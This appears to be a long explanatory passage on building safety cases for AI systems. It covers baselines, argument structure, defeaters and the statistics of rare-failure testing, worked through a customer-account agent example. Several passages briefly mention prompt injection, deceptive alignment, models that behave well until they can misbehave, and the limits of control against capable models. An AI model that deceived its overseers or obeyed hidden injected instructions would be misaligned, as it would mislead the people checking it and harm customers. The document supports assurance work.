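- **Unknowable:** Nobody can observe what a defendant whom a court kept in jail would have done on bail.
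- **Delayed:** A supplier's fraud may come to light years after an official approved the contract.
- **Expensive:** Three experts could each spend five hours judging a research paper, but not every paper.
- **Withheld:** An organisation could measure how well its reviewers perform but may prefer not to.

For such cases, Lee and colleagues propose a marginal-risk pattern, one of several reusable arguments they present. Its top claim is that the AI system is at least as safe as a named comparator for a given task. The safety case's author first justifies the choice of comparator and checks that both systems face the same tasks in the same setting. Testers then compare how consistent the systems are when someone rewords the input, how well they do the safety-relevant parts of the task, and how they perform in structured contests, such as one where an opponent tries to make them fail. Finally,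 the author combines the results to show what statisticians call non-inferiority, meaning that, at a stated confidence level, the AI system is not worse than the comparator by more than a margin fixed beforehand.

Combining scores from several measures can hide a bad score behind good ones. Chen and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which one system ranks above another only if it is no worse on every chosen measure and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the safety case's author must call the systems incomparable and say what further tests would settle the matter.

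Lee and colleagues applied the pattern to a government pilot for evaluating tenders, which are suppliers' bids for public contracts. Two officials normally score each bid independently and settle any differences by discussion or through a third person. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one official. The team gave the model the bid and the scoring rules but did not train it on past decisions, because it might then have agreed with officials simply by imitating them.

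In a trial on 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency rate was 3.0% between two people and 2.8% between a person and the AI. The team had set a limit of 5% and reported that the AI's result was below it with 95% confidence. They concluded that the government could safely adopt the system alongside the existing process or to replace part of it.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in 200 bids is less than half a bid. Meeting the 5% limit also does not show that the AI is "no worse", because Lee and colleagues applied the limit to the AI pair's own inconsistency rate, not to the gap between the pairs. An AI pair with a rate of 4.9% would have passed despite being over one and a half times as inconsistent as two people. The stated confidence is also doubtful if the rates are shares of bids. A pair with a true rate of 5% would have five or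 fewer inconsistent bids in 200 about 6% of the time, so even five would fall just short of 95% confidence.

Agreement is also weak evidence that the scores are right, since two reviewers who both favour large suppliers will agree with each other. In a related trial of document review, Chen and colleagues found that adding an AI reviewer mildly shifted the scores in a way that might help large vendors. The AI and a person also generally agreed less than two people did. They advise saving scarce expert checks for critical cases where the AI and the human reviewer disagree. Those checks would miss mistakes that both reviewers make, so an author could also add some bids with planted faults that no one would dispute, such as a missing insurance certificate.

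### Unmeasured and poor baselines

Organisations often accept their existing process because it has not caused a major failure or they have nothing better. Chen and colleagues note that organisations rarely measure its risk. Across 112 studies, Lee and colleagues found that authors who claimed a system was "no worse" than another often did not say whether the other had been shown to be safe. Developers of general-purpose models have a similar problem. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

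The company could easily get its own baseline wrong. Suppose it took the figure of 20 errors per million from customer complaints, which missed the errors that customers never noticed, and the staff really made 50 per million. The board might then reject an agent that made 300 serious errors a year and keep a process that made 500. Conversely, if auditors checked the staff's work closely but relied on complaints to find the agent's errors, the agent could look safer than the staff while doing more harm.

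An accurate baseline can also reflect poor performance. If an understaffed department made 100 serious errors per million tasks, the agent's allowance would be 1,000 a year. The company could instead use its best-run team as the comparator. The ALARP claim also helps, because the company would still have to make the phone calls even if the agent were well within its allowance.

### Harms the old system never caused

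Koessler and colleagues recommend marginal risk mainly for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. If AI creates a new kind of harm, there is no baseline risk to subtract. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates and incident reports to estimate the risk without AI, except in scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, which have no baseline. Without a baseline, the safety case's author has to set a limit on the total risk.

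The agent could pass a comparison with the staff and still expose customers to a new risk, that of many serious errors at once. Employees make their mistakes one at a time, but wording that fools the agent on one account may work on every other, and fraudsters could use it thousands of times in a night before anyone noticed. If this happened once in 20 years and caused 2,000 serious errors, it would add an average of 100 a year to the agent's 90 ordinary errors. The total of 190 would still be within the allowance of 200. The company therefore needs a separate limit for mass failures, and perhaps a cap on how many bank details the agent can change in an hour without an employee's approval.

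Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the AI adds no risks that would overwhelm existing safeguards. Yet in their own trial they identified prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the AI in a document, as a new exposure. An author who makes the same assumption should support it with separate evidence, because the comparison with the old process cannot show that it is true.

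### When developers use each other as the baseline

A developer of general-purpose AI can compare a new model with the world before such models existed, or with the most dangerous model already available. The second comparison makes some sense because releasing a model may add little risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety frameworks of at least six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully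 increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the competitor.

Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can judge a competitor's abilities and safeguards well enough from outside. Even with perfect information, relaxing safeguards against misuse would leave the total risk unchanged only if attackers knew about the competitor's model, could easily switch to it and gained nothing from using both. The argument for relaxing safeguards is even weaker for accidents, because the harm from bad medical advice, for example, grows with the number of people who receive it. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

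Small increases also compound. If each new model may carry 10% more risk than the riskiest one on the market, the risk can more than double in eight releases without any developer exceeding its 10%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model could look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk became unacceptable, and asks developers to state which baseline they use. Models that anyone can download make the problem worse because, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out, nobody can effectively withdraw them, so any risk they add to the baseline stays there.

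A reasonable reply is that no developer can hold down the total risk alone, which was the reasoning behind Anthropic's 2026 policy change. GovAI, the research centre where Williams works, thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave promises in place that it would not follow. But GovAI also worried, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

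Fixing the baseline to a date prevents the gradual drift. Anthropic does this in its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, where it suggests comparing what a team could do with the new model to what it could do with only the best models of 2023. The company with the customer-account agent will face the same choice when it upgrades to a newer version. Last year's agent will be the easiest comparator, but if each version is allowed to be slightly worse than the one before, errors will gradually rise past 200 a year. The limit should stay tied to the original audit of the staff, and the company will have to keep the records because nobody can repeat that audit once the agent has taken over the work.

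## Structuring the argument when failures cannot all be listed

The water heater's engineers addressed each hazard on a list, so their conclusion was only as good as the list. Safety arguments tend to fail here even for well-understood machines. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no modern aircraft accident has come from engineers failing to check that the system met its safety requirements. The fault was in the requirements, which had missed a hazard or handled it badly. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the requirements did not address the failure of a single sensor.

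A list of the customer-account agent's possible failures will have far more gaps than a similar list for an aircraft. The author therefore has to divide the top claim so that readers can see where the gaps are likely to be, and then argue separately about the failures the list leaves out.

### Dividing by harm, pathway and stage

The list of harms is the easiest to complete, because it depends on what the agent can do and not on what people might write to it. Engineers can take each of the agent's permissions, such as issuing refunds or resetting passwords, and ask what the worst result would be. Money might go to the wrong person, a stranger might see private details, or a customer might lose access to an account. If the software blocks every other action, the list is close to complete for harm done through the accounts. It doesn't cover harm from the agent's replies, such as bad advice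 about a debt.

Each harm can come about in more ways than an author can list, but the author can still choose categories that cover them all. For example, every misdirected refund results from either an error that somebody deliberately provoked or one that nobody intended. These categories don't identify every specific failure, though, because the first includes tricks that fraudsters haven't invented yet.

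The author can also divide the argument by stage of the system's life, from design and testing through operation to retirement. The stages are easy to list in full, but the list covers opportunities to control hazards, not the hazards themselves. It mainly helps the author notice stages they have neglected, such as when they have ten pieces of evidence from before launch but none about what happens when the underlying model changes.

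Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, combine several divisions in a procedure that they designed for catastrophic risks:

1. Describe the whole system and the setting in which it will run.
2. Replace "no catastrophe" with specific unacceptable outcomes.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the model.
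4. Divide the system into subsystems.
5. Argue that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone.
6. Argue that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one together.

The final step needs particular care because complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions between parts that are all working correctly, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). For example, the agent might follow its rules when it resets a password for a thief who controls the customer's email account. The company's website might then follow its own rules and accept the new password as proof of identity for a change of bank details, so that the thief receives the customer's refunds.

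### A separate claim about unlisted failures

The heater case explicitly assumed that its list of hazards was complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends writing out such "completeness claims" so that reviewers can challenge them. The heater's engineers could defend theirs with decades of accident reports, but the agent's author lacks such evidence and should instead make the weaker claim that unlisted failures will be few and that staff will stop each one before it does much harm.

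Barrett and colleagues examine a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Evaluators can test whether a model helps with conventional attacks, but they can't test for a type of attack that nobody has invented. The argument about novel attacks therefore depends on a quick response. Barrett and colleagues use hypothetical figures in which monitoring detects a new type of attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five more, and the model goes offline within another day. No novel attack has cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection, so an attack that used the model should not either.

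Several steps in this argument are doubtful. Attackers try to avoid detection, and some have exploited security flaws for long periods before anyone noticed. Counting losses from the day of detection leaves out any that happened earlier. The developer might also hesitate to switch off a profitable product. More generally, Barrett and colleagues argue that if monitoring might miss something, the safety case's author should estimate the remaining risk, but nobody can properly estimate the risk of a harm nobody has thought of. They suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it whatever the cause.

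### Four reasons why a harm might not happen

Each branch of the argument must end in a reason to believe that the harm will not happen, or will only rarely. Clymer and colleagues sort these reasons into four types. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A control argument is that measures around the system, such as monitoring or restricted access, would prevent the harm even if the system could otherwise cause it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system, though able to cause the harm, reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument is that AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

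Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the types in this order as AI becomes more capable. Inability arguments stop working first, and Anthropic can no longer make a strong one about biology. Control arguments work for longer, but according to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), they rely on the assumption that human testers can find attacks at least as good as the model's own. That assumption is hard to defend once the model is about as skilled as human experts.

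Trustworthiness arguments can in principle hold however capable a model becomes, but evidence for them is hard to get. Users collectively spend far more effort than testers trying to make a model misbehave. Some inputs that cause disastrous behaviour may be too rare to appear in tests but still occur in use. Developers would also have to rule out the possibility that a model is behaving well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Deferring to AI advisers does not avoid these problems, because the developer must first show that the advisers are trustworthy. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that only inability arguments had fairly well-established methods, and that developers would come to depend on other kinds of argument just as the stakes rose.

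An inability argument is little use for the customer-account agent, since any agent that can issue refunds can issue wrong ones. The company would use control arguments for changes to bank details, because it phones the customer before making them. For routine work, it would use a trustworthiness argument based on test results. A second AI model that checked each refund would be another control. Deference would mean letting an AI reviewer decide whether the agent was safe enough to launch.

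### Adding failures as testers find them

Lee and colleagues propose a "discovery-driven evaluation" pattern for failures that show up only in realistic testing or use. The top claim is only that the system is safe for certain tasks, in a certain setting, under certain controls. The safety case's author then argues that the controls work, that each failure found so far has an explanation and a fix, and that the failure rate after the fix is below a limit at a stated confidence level. The author also documents the search for failures and links it to monitoring, so that new findings lead to changes in the argument.

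In the kettle example, the agent refunded the same broken kettle twice after two messages described it differently. The engineers should propose explanations and test them, because adding the two messages to the test set would not be enough. Perhaps the agent compared the wording of the messages instead of the order numbers, or perhaps the refund software was slow to record the first payment. If the agent ignored order numbers, a rule that blocks a second refund on the same item would stop every failure of this kind, however customers word their messages. If the records were slow, the rule might not work, because it would rely on the same late records. The engineers then test the fix on duplicate claims that they did not use to develop it.

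This procedure deals well with failures that testers have found, but a record of fixes cannot show how many failures remain. A month without a new kind of failure may mean that few are left or that the testers have run out of ideas. The author also still needs an acceptance criterion to set the limit. The discovery-driven pattern is still mostly a proposal, because Lee and colleagues used their marginal-risk pattern instead in the trial with suppliers' bids. Its dependence on monitoring is also a practical concern, because at most a tenth of the 112 studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions after launch.

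### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from the model to the system and society around it. This four-layer argument is called BIG for "balanced, integrated and grounded".

| Layer | What the author argues | A question about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Benefits, risks and limits on people's freedom are fairly distributed | Do customers with poor English suffer more errors while the company keeps the savings? |
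| System | The whole system, including the people who work with it, stays safe in its setting | Will staff still notice a strange refund after months of good ones? |
| Purpose-specific model | A model trained for one job meets the safety requirements of the system | If the company trains a fraud detector, does it catch enough fraud? |
| General-purpose model | The model's dangerous abilities are absent or under control | Can a hidden instruction take over the language model? |

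The layers are useful because a hazard in one can become a requirement in another. Habli and colleagues describe an AI system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change in dose can be dangerous. The first version recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The developers then penalized large dose changes during training, and the new version recommended them in 8% of cases.

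The system layer has separate claims for operation inside and outside the intended setting, so in principle they cover every situation. It also links the list of hazardous scenarios to an argument about how people produced, reviewed and updated the list. A careful process makes an important omission less likely but cannot rule one out. The layer for general-purpose models is the least developed. Habli and colleagues redraw Clymer's four types of argument there but warn that research on such arguments is at an early stage and has had no independent scrutiny. The company would also need the model's developer to supply much of the evidence for that layer.

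### Have frontier AI safety cases lost touch with engineering?

Habli is also one of the critics who think that safety cases for frontier AI have drifted too far from established practice. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power. That justification fails if the researchers don't adopt those industries' methods.

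One criticism of published work is that it concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. The developer tests the model, finds no unacceptable behaviour and concludes that it is safe. In aerospace, engineers can also justify a system's safety by the decisions they made throughout its development, so the tests before release are only one part of the argument. For AI, these earlier decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to build a type of model whose reasoning people can't read. The argument should also continue after release until the system is retired.

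Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a safety case whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and a model that can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, they divide the argument into development, deployment and post-deployment, and cite evidence for every stage.

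A separate example about weapons starts with a model that learns dangerous information from training data too large to clean completely. Developers can train the model on human feedback so that it refuses harmful requests, then add "deliberative alignment", which teaches it to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named person has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, including risks the safeguards introduce, such as the tendency of models trained on human feedback to flatter their users.

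Researchers who write lighter "sketches" of safety cases can fairly reply that the field is new and has no standards comparable to those for cars or aircraft. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge both points and describe the existing evaluation methods as rigorous. Bloomfield and Rushby share many of the critics' concerns but accept that the traditional process is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because developers don't know where people will use them. The worked case is also incomplete. Its top goal covers catastrophe in general, but its argument addresses only two of what Feakins and colleagues call many hazardous events and has no claim about the others. Such gaps are acceptable in an illustration, and they should be equally acceptable in the sketches.

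The comparison with aerospace is also imperfect, because developers learn what a model can do only after training it. But the critics are right that design decisions belong in the argument. For example, capping how many times the agent can change bank details limits the damage from failures nobody has foreseen, which tests before launch can't do.

### Recording doubts and settling them

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. Some defeaters contradict the claim directly, as when a customer shows that the agent sent her refund to a stranger. Others cast doubt on the evidence, perhaps because half the test tasks are duplicates. Still others are reasons why the evidence, even if accurate, does not support the claim. For example, the tests might cover only messages in English when a fifth of customers write in other languages.

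Bloomfield and Rushby have made defeaters, or reasons to doubt an argument, central to a method called *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The safety case writer first builds the argument, then searches systematically for defeaters, and keeps the answered ones in the finished case. One purpose is to counter bias, since people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. Barrett and colleagues mention outside reviewers of a missile defence system who found a risk of accidental launch, partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

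For each defeater, the author should record which claim it affects, what evidence would settle it and who is responsible for it. If the doubt proves unfounded, the author marks it as refuted. If the doubt is correct, the author must change the system or the argument. A minor doubt can remain as a "residual doubt" if someone assesses the risk and accepts it. Until the author has dealt with a defeater in one of these ways, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it.

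Some teams summarise their progress as the share of defeaters resolved, such as 8 out of 10. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this measure does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The two that remain might be trivial or fatal to the argument, and a team that searches harder for defeaters can end up with a lower score.

### The agent's argument tree

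In its safety case, the company divides its allowance of 200 serious errors a year between failures on its list and failures not on it. When testers find a new kind of failure, they add it to the list.

- Goal 1: The agent is safe enough to handle the company's customer-account tasks.
  - Context: The agent handles 10 million tasks a year and may make no more than 200 serious errors.
  - Strategy: Set separate limits for listed and unlisted failures, then deal with mass failures and ALARP.
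  - Goal 1.1: Listed failures cause no more than 150 serious errors a year.
    - Strategy: Divide the errors by harm and add the limits.
    - Goal 1.1.1: Money goes to the wrong person no more than 80 times.
    - Goal 1.1.2: Private details reach the wrong person no more than 40 times.
    - Goal 1.1.3: All other listed harms occur no more than 30 times.
      - Solution for all three: Results of the trial, with phone calls before changes of bank details.
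  - Goal 1.2: Unlisted failures cause no more than 50 serious errors a year.
    - Strategy: Multiply the number of new kinds of failure by the most errors that each can cause.
    - Goal 1.2.1: No more than 5 new kinds appear in a year.
      - Solution: Log of new kinds found during the trial.
      - Defeater A: The trial reused last year's requests, but fraudsters will invent new tricks.
    - Goal 1.2.2: Staff stop each new kind before it causes more than 10 serious errors.
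      - Solution: Record of a drill in which staff had to find and stop planted faults.
      - Defeater B: Customers would have complained about every planted fault, but real errors can go unnoticed.
  - Goal 1.3: Even if staff notice nothing, no failure changes more than 100 customers' bank details in a night.
    - Solution: Test of the software that enforces this limit.
  - Goal 1.4: The remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
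    - Solution: Comparison of the costs and benefits of further safety measures.

As it stands, the company can't launch the agent. The two defeaters leave Goals 1.2.1 and 1.2.2 unsupported, so Goal 1.2 and Goal 1 are unsupported as well, however good the trial results are.

The company might try to answer Defeater B by having auditors check 500 random tasks a day. The agent handles about 27,000 tasks a day, so by the time a hidden fault had caused 10 errors, the auditors would have had only about a 17% chance of seeing at least one. The doubt is therefore justified, and the company has to change the system. It could notify customers of every refund and account change, using their old contact details. It could also allow the agent to send private details only to an address already on file. Staff would then repeat the drill with errors that customers would previously have missed.

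Nobody can refute Defeater A before launch, because it concerns tricks that do not exist yet. The company can instead narrow Goal 1 to a first stage in which the agent handles a tenth of the tasks and only small refunds. Under these limits, the company could tolerate more new kinds of failure, and it would learn how often they appear before expanding the agent's work.

### When multiplying confidence misleads

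A board may want to know how confident the author is in the whole argument. If a claim depends on several independent smaller claims, the author can multiply their probabilities. Barrett and colleagues did this for the part of the cyber argument about taking the model offline within seven days. That part has seven components, so 95% confidence overall would require about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Few predictions about how executives will behave under pressure deserve that much confidence. A more thorough author may also get a lower overall figure, since every extra claim adds some doubt.

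Multiplying the confidence in each claim gives the wrong overall confidence when the claims share an assumption. Goals 1.1, 1.2.1 and 1.2.2 all assume that staff recognise a serious error when they see one. Suppose the author is 95% sure of this assumption and, if it is true, 99% sure of each goal. If the assumption is false, all three goals fail.

- Confidence in each goal: 0.95 × 0.99 = 94%
- Result of multiplying the three: 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 83%
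- Actual confidence that all three are true: 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 92%

Multiplying counts the same doubt three times, so the result here is too pessimistic. With safeguards that back each other up, the same mistake is more dangerous because it makes the result too optimistic. For example, suppose two checks on refunds have the same probabilities and also share an assumption. Each fails about 6% of the time, and both fail whenever the assumption is false, which is 5% of the time. Multiplying their failure rates would give a joint rate of about 0.35%, about one-fourteenth of the true rate.

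The remedy for claims that share an assumption is to make the assumption a separate claim, estimate its probability once, and then estimate the probabilities of the other claims given that it is true. Barrett and colleagues point out that claims can also be linked because the same team or budget supports them. A more cautious method is to add up each claim's probability of being false and subtract the total from 100%. If the individual estimates are right, the result never overstates the probability that all the claims are true, even when they are linked, but in a large argument it can easily fall to zero.

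The individual estimates are often little more than guesses. To make them more consistent, Barrett and colleagues had 50 instances of the language model GPT-4o mini play experts from different fields and revise their answers in rounds. In repeated runs, the average probability that commercial incentives would discourage developers from shutting a model down was 67%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. This consistency is only limited evidence that the estimates are accurate, because copies of one model share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes.

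Practitioners are sceptical of these numbers. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 participants viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute figures, and use them mainly to compare versions of an argument or to decide which claim needs more work. The company's board would learn more from the tree with its unresolved defeaters marked than from a single percentage.

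## What passing tests can prove about rare failures

In the customer-account agent's argument tree, the claims about listed failures all rest on the results of one trial. The required length of that trial depends on the failure rates in the claims, and is easiest to calculate for a trial in which nothing goes wrong.

### The upper bound after a clean run

Suppose the agent makes a serious error on a fraction p of its tasks. It then has a 1 − p chance of getting a random task right, and a (1 − p)^n chance of getting n independent tasks right. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

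(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This formula gives the earlier figures for the agent. After the first 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. To lower the bound to the staff's rate of 20 errors per million, the agent needs 3/0.00002 = 150,000 clean tests. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the agent needs 230,000.

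The chance that the agent's failure rate is below the bound depends on both the test results and what else the company knows about the agent, so "95% confidence" doesn't necessarily mean a 95% chance, though people often read it that way.

### Leaving room for a few errors

A good agent can easily fail a test that allows no errors. The company expected the agent to make 90 serious errors a year, or 9 per million tasks, with phone calls before changes of bank details. That is less than half the limit, but an agent with this error rate has only a 26% chance of completing 150,000 tasks without a serious error. The company can give it a better chance of passing by planning a longer trial that allows some errors.

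| Serious errors allowed | Tasks needed to support a limit of 20 per million | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 9 per million passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 237,000 | 37% |
| 3 | 388,000 | 54% |
| 8 | 722,000 | 79% |

In every row, an agent exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time. The last column is the trial's power, the chance that it passes a system that should pass.

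The company has to choose its row before the trial starts. Suppose the testers plan for no errors, see one in the first 150,000 tasks and then extend the trial to 237,000. This gives the agent two chances to pass, and an agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit would now pass nearly 8% of the time.

Repairing the agent after an error is worse, because the earlier results come from a version that no longer exists. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, which may do more damage than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in the fix except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure, so the count of passed tests should go back to zero.

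Dividing a claim also increases the testing needed to support it. The agent's tree limits one group of harms to 30 errors a year, or 3 per million tasks, and supporting that limit takes about a million tasks without an error of that kind. Supporting the combined limit of 150 a year takes about 200,000 tasks without any error the limit covers. Unless some harms are much worse than others, the author should test the total and use the division by harm to look for gaps.

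### Stopping a trial early

Testers can legitimately decide as the results come in if they use a sequential test. After each task, they apply rules fixed beforehand to choose whether to pass the system, fail it or continue testing. The best-known version is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald introduced in 1945. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (Shim, 2025) traces it to quality control in the Second World War.

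The testers would compare two possible failure rates for the agent, the limit of 20 per million and the hoped-for 9 per million. As results come in, they divide the probability of those results at 9 per million by their probability at 20 per million. Each task without an error raises this ratio very slightly, and each error multiplies it by 9/20. The agent passes if the ratio reaches 16, which is the 80% chance of passing the testers want for an agent at 9 per million divided by the 5% chance they allow for an agent at the limit. It fails if the ratio drops to about 0.2.

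An agent that makes no errors passes after about 252,000 tasks, and each error adds about 73,000 tasks. If the true error rate is 9 per million, the trial takes about 500,000 tasks on average, roughly 30% fewer than the fixed trial with similar power. A single trial can still run past 722,000 tasks, especially if the true rate is between 9 and 20 per million, so testers usually set a maximum length.

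### Showing that a dangerous ability is absent

Inability arguments use the same arithmetic, but the "event" is now the model succeeding at something dangerous, and a clean run is one in which it never does. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) sets this up as a one-sided test. Testers assume that the model succeeds at least as often as some threshold rate, and they reject that assumption only if the results would be very unlikely under it. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the ability is absent, as a safety case should. The paper derives exact tests for small samples and a sequential version that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the model lacks the ability.

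They also applied these tools to published evaluations. Several widely cited ones had reported that a dangerous ability was absent but were underpowered for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

If a model had failed all ten attempts at the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues discuss, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate would still have been 26%. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1 in 100 takes 299 failures in a row. Even 1 in 100 may be too high, since an attacker who can try a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

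Testing for more abilities makes a false all-clear more likely. If a model is exactly at the threshold for each of ten abilities, and the tests are independent and use 95% confidence, there is a 40% chance that at least one test wrongly clears it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of abilities, so each of the ten tests has to reach 99.5% confidence, which takes about 77% more clean trials. The Simes correction is less strict. It ranks the ten results and permits an error of 0.5% for the strongest, 1% for the next and so on up to 5%, and the set passes if any one result meets its limit. Used alone, this shows only that at least one of the ten abilities is below the threshold, which is rarely what a safety case has to establish.

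A developer that releases a model only if it passes all ten tests doesn't need a correction, because a model with even one of the dangerous abilities has at most a 5% chance of being released. The correction matters when a developer wants to make a separate claim about each ability whose test the model passed.

### Why testing alone cannot reach very low rates

Engineers ran into the limits of 3/n long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software with no more than a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the software would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average. Observing one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

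Butler and Finelli of NASA also asked whether engineers could shorten testing by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them achieves less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

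According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who knows nothing else about a system can give it only an even chance of following a failure-free period with another of the same length. If the agent completes 3,000 tasks without a serious error, this observer should think it as likely as not to make one in the next 3,000, which it would handle in under three hours. To be confident of a much lower rate, the observer needs other evidence or must extrapolate from less rare failures. In one of their examples, engineers who want a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially have to believe the system meets that target before they start testing.

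Very reliable software can still exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But people knew this from running many switches for years, and a safety case for a launch has to be written before that kind of record exists.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, waiting for that one failure would take 1.3 years instead of a million. The company can speed up testing of the agent in a similar way by running thousands of copies at once. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible, but they thought this shifted the doubt to the test software and the "oracle", the person or program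 that decides whether each result is correct.

The oracle is probably the main expense in testing the agent. An employee who takes two minutes to check a task would need 5,000 hours for 150,000 tasks. A limit of one error a year would require 30 million tasks, which would take a million hours to check. A program could check them faster, but if it missed half of the serious errors, the upper bound would double to 6/n.

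Other writers have cited Littlewood and Strigini for a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can carry out. If the evidence can't support a requirement, they prefer loosening it, at least at first, and openly deciding whether society accepts the risk, rather than claiming more than the evidence shows.

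### When one set of tests covers several settings

An upper bound applies only to the mix of tasks that the testers drew from. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore bases its assessment on the operational profile, a description of how people will use the system. The agent may have more than one profile, for example if the company owns several brands with different kinds of customers.

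In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) work out when testers can measure a model's error rate in several such environments at once. If the environments have nothing in common, each needs its own tests, so ten environments need about ten times as many tests as one. If they overlap, testers can draw tasks from one shared pool and reweight the results. A task that is twice as common in one environment as in the pool counts double in that environment's error rate.

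The number of tests then grows in proportion to 1 + V, where V measures how far the environments are from the best common pool. For each type of task in each environment, the testers divide its share in the environment by its share in the pool, subtract 1 and square the result. They then average the squares for each environment, weighting each type of task by its share in the pool. The best pool is the one that makes the largest of these averages as small as possible, and V is that largest average.

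Suppose customers of one brand send 80% refund requests and 20% password resets, while customers of another send the reverse. The best shared pool is half refund requests and half password resets. For the first brand, V is 0.5 × (1.6 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, and it is the same for the second. Covering both brands therefore takes about 1.36 times as many tests as covering one. If one brand's customers sent only refund requests and the other's sent only password resets, V would be 1, the factor would be 2, and sharing a pool would save no tests.

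This works only if a refund request is the same task for both brands. If their refund policies differ, the testers have to treat the requests as different tasks, and the overlap disappears. The method also doesn't make rare failures easier to find. It measures an error rate to within a chosen margin, and halving the margin takes four times as many tests.

### Why passing tests cannot show that a system never fails

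Some claims are about rules, such as "the agent never sends private details to a stranger". Wu and colleagues prove that testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs cannot, in general, certify such a claim. These testers can't even count the model's failures to within a given tolerance unless they test a large share of all possible inputs.

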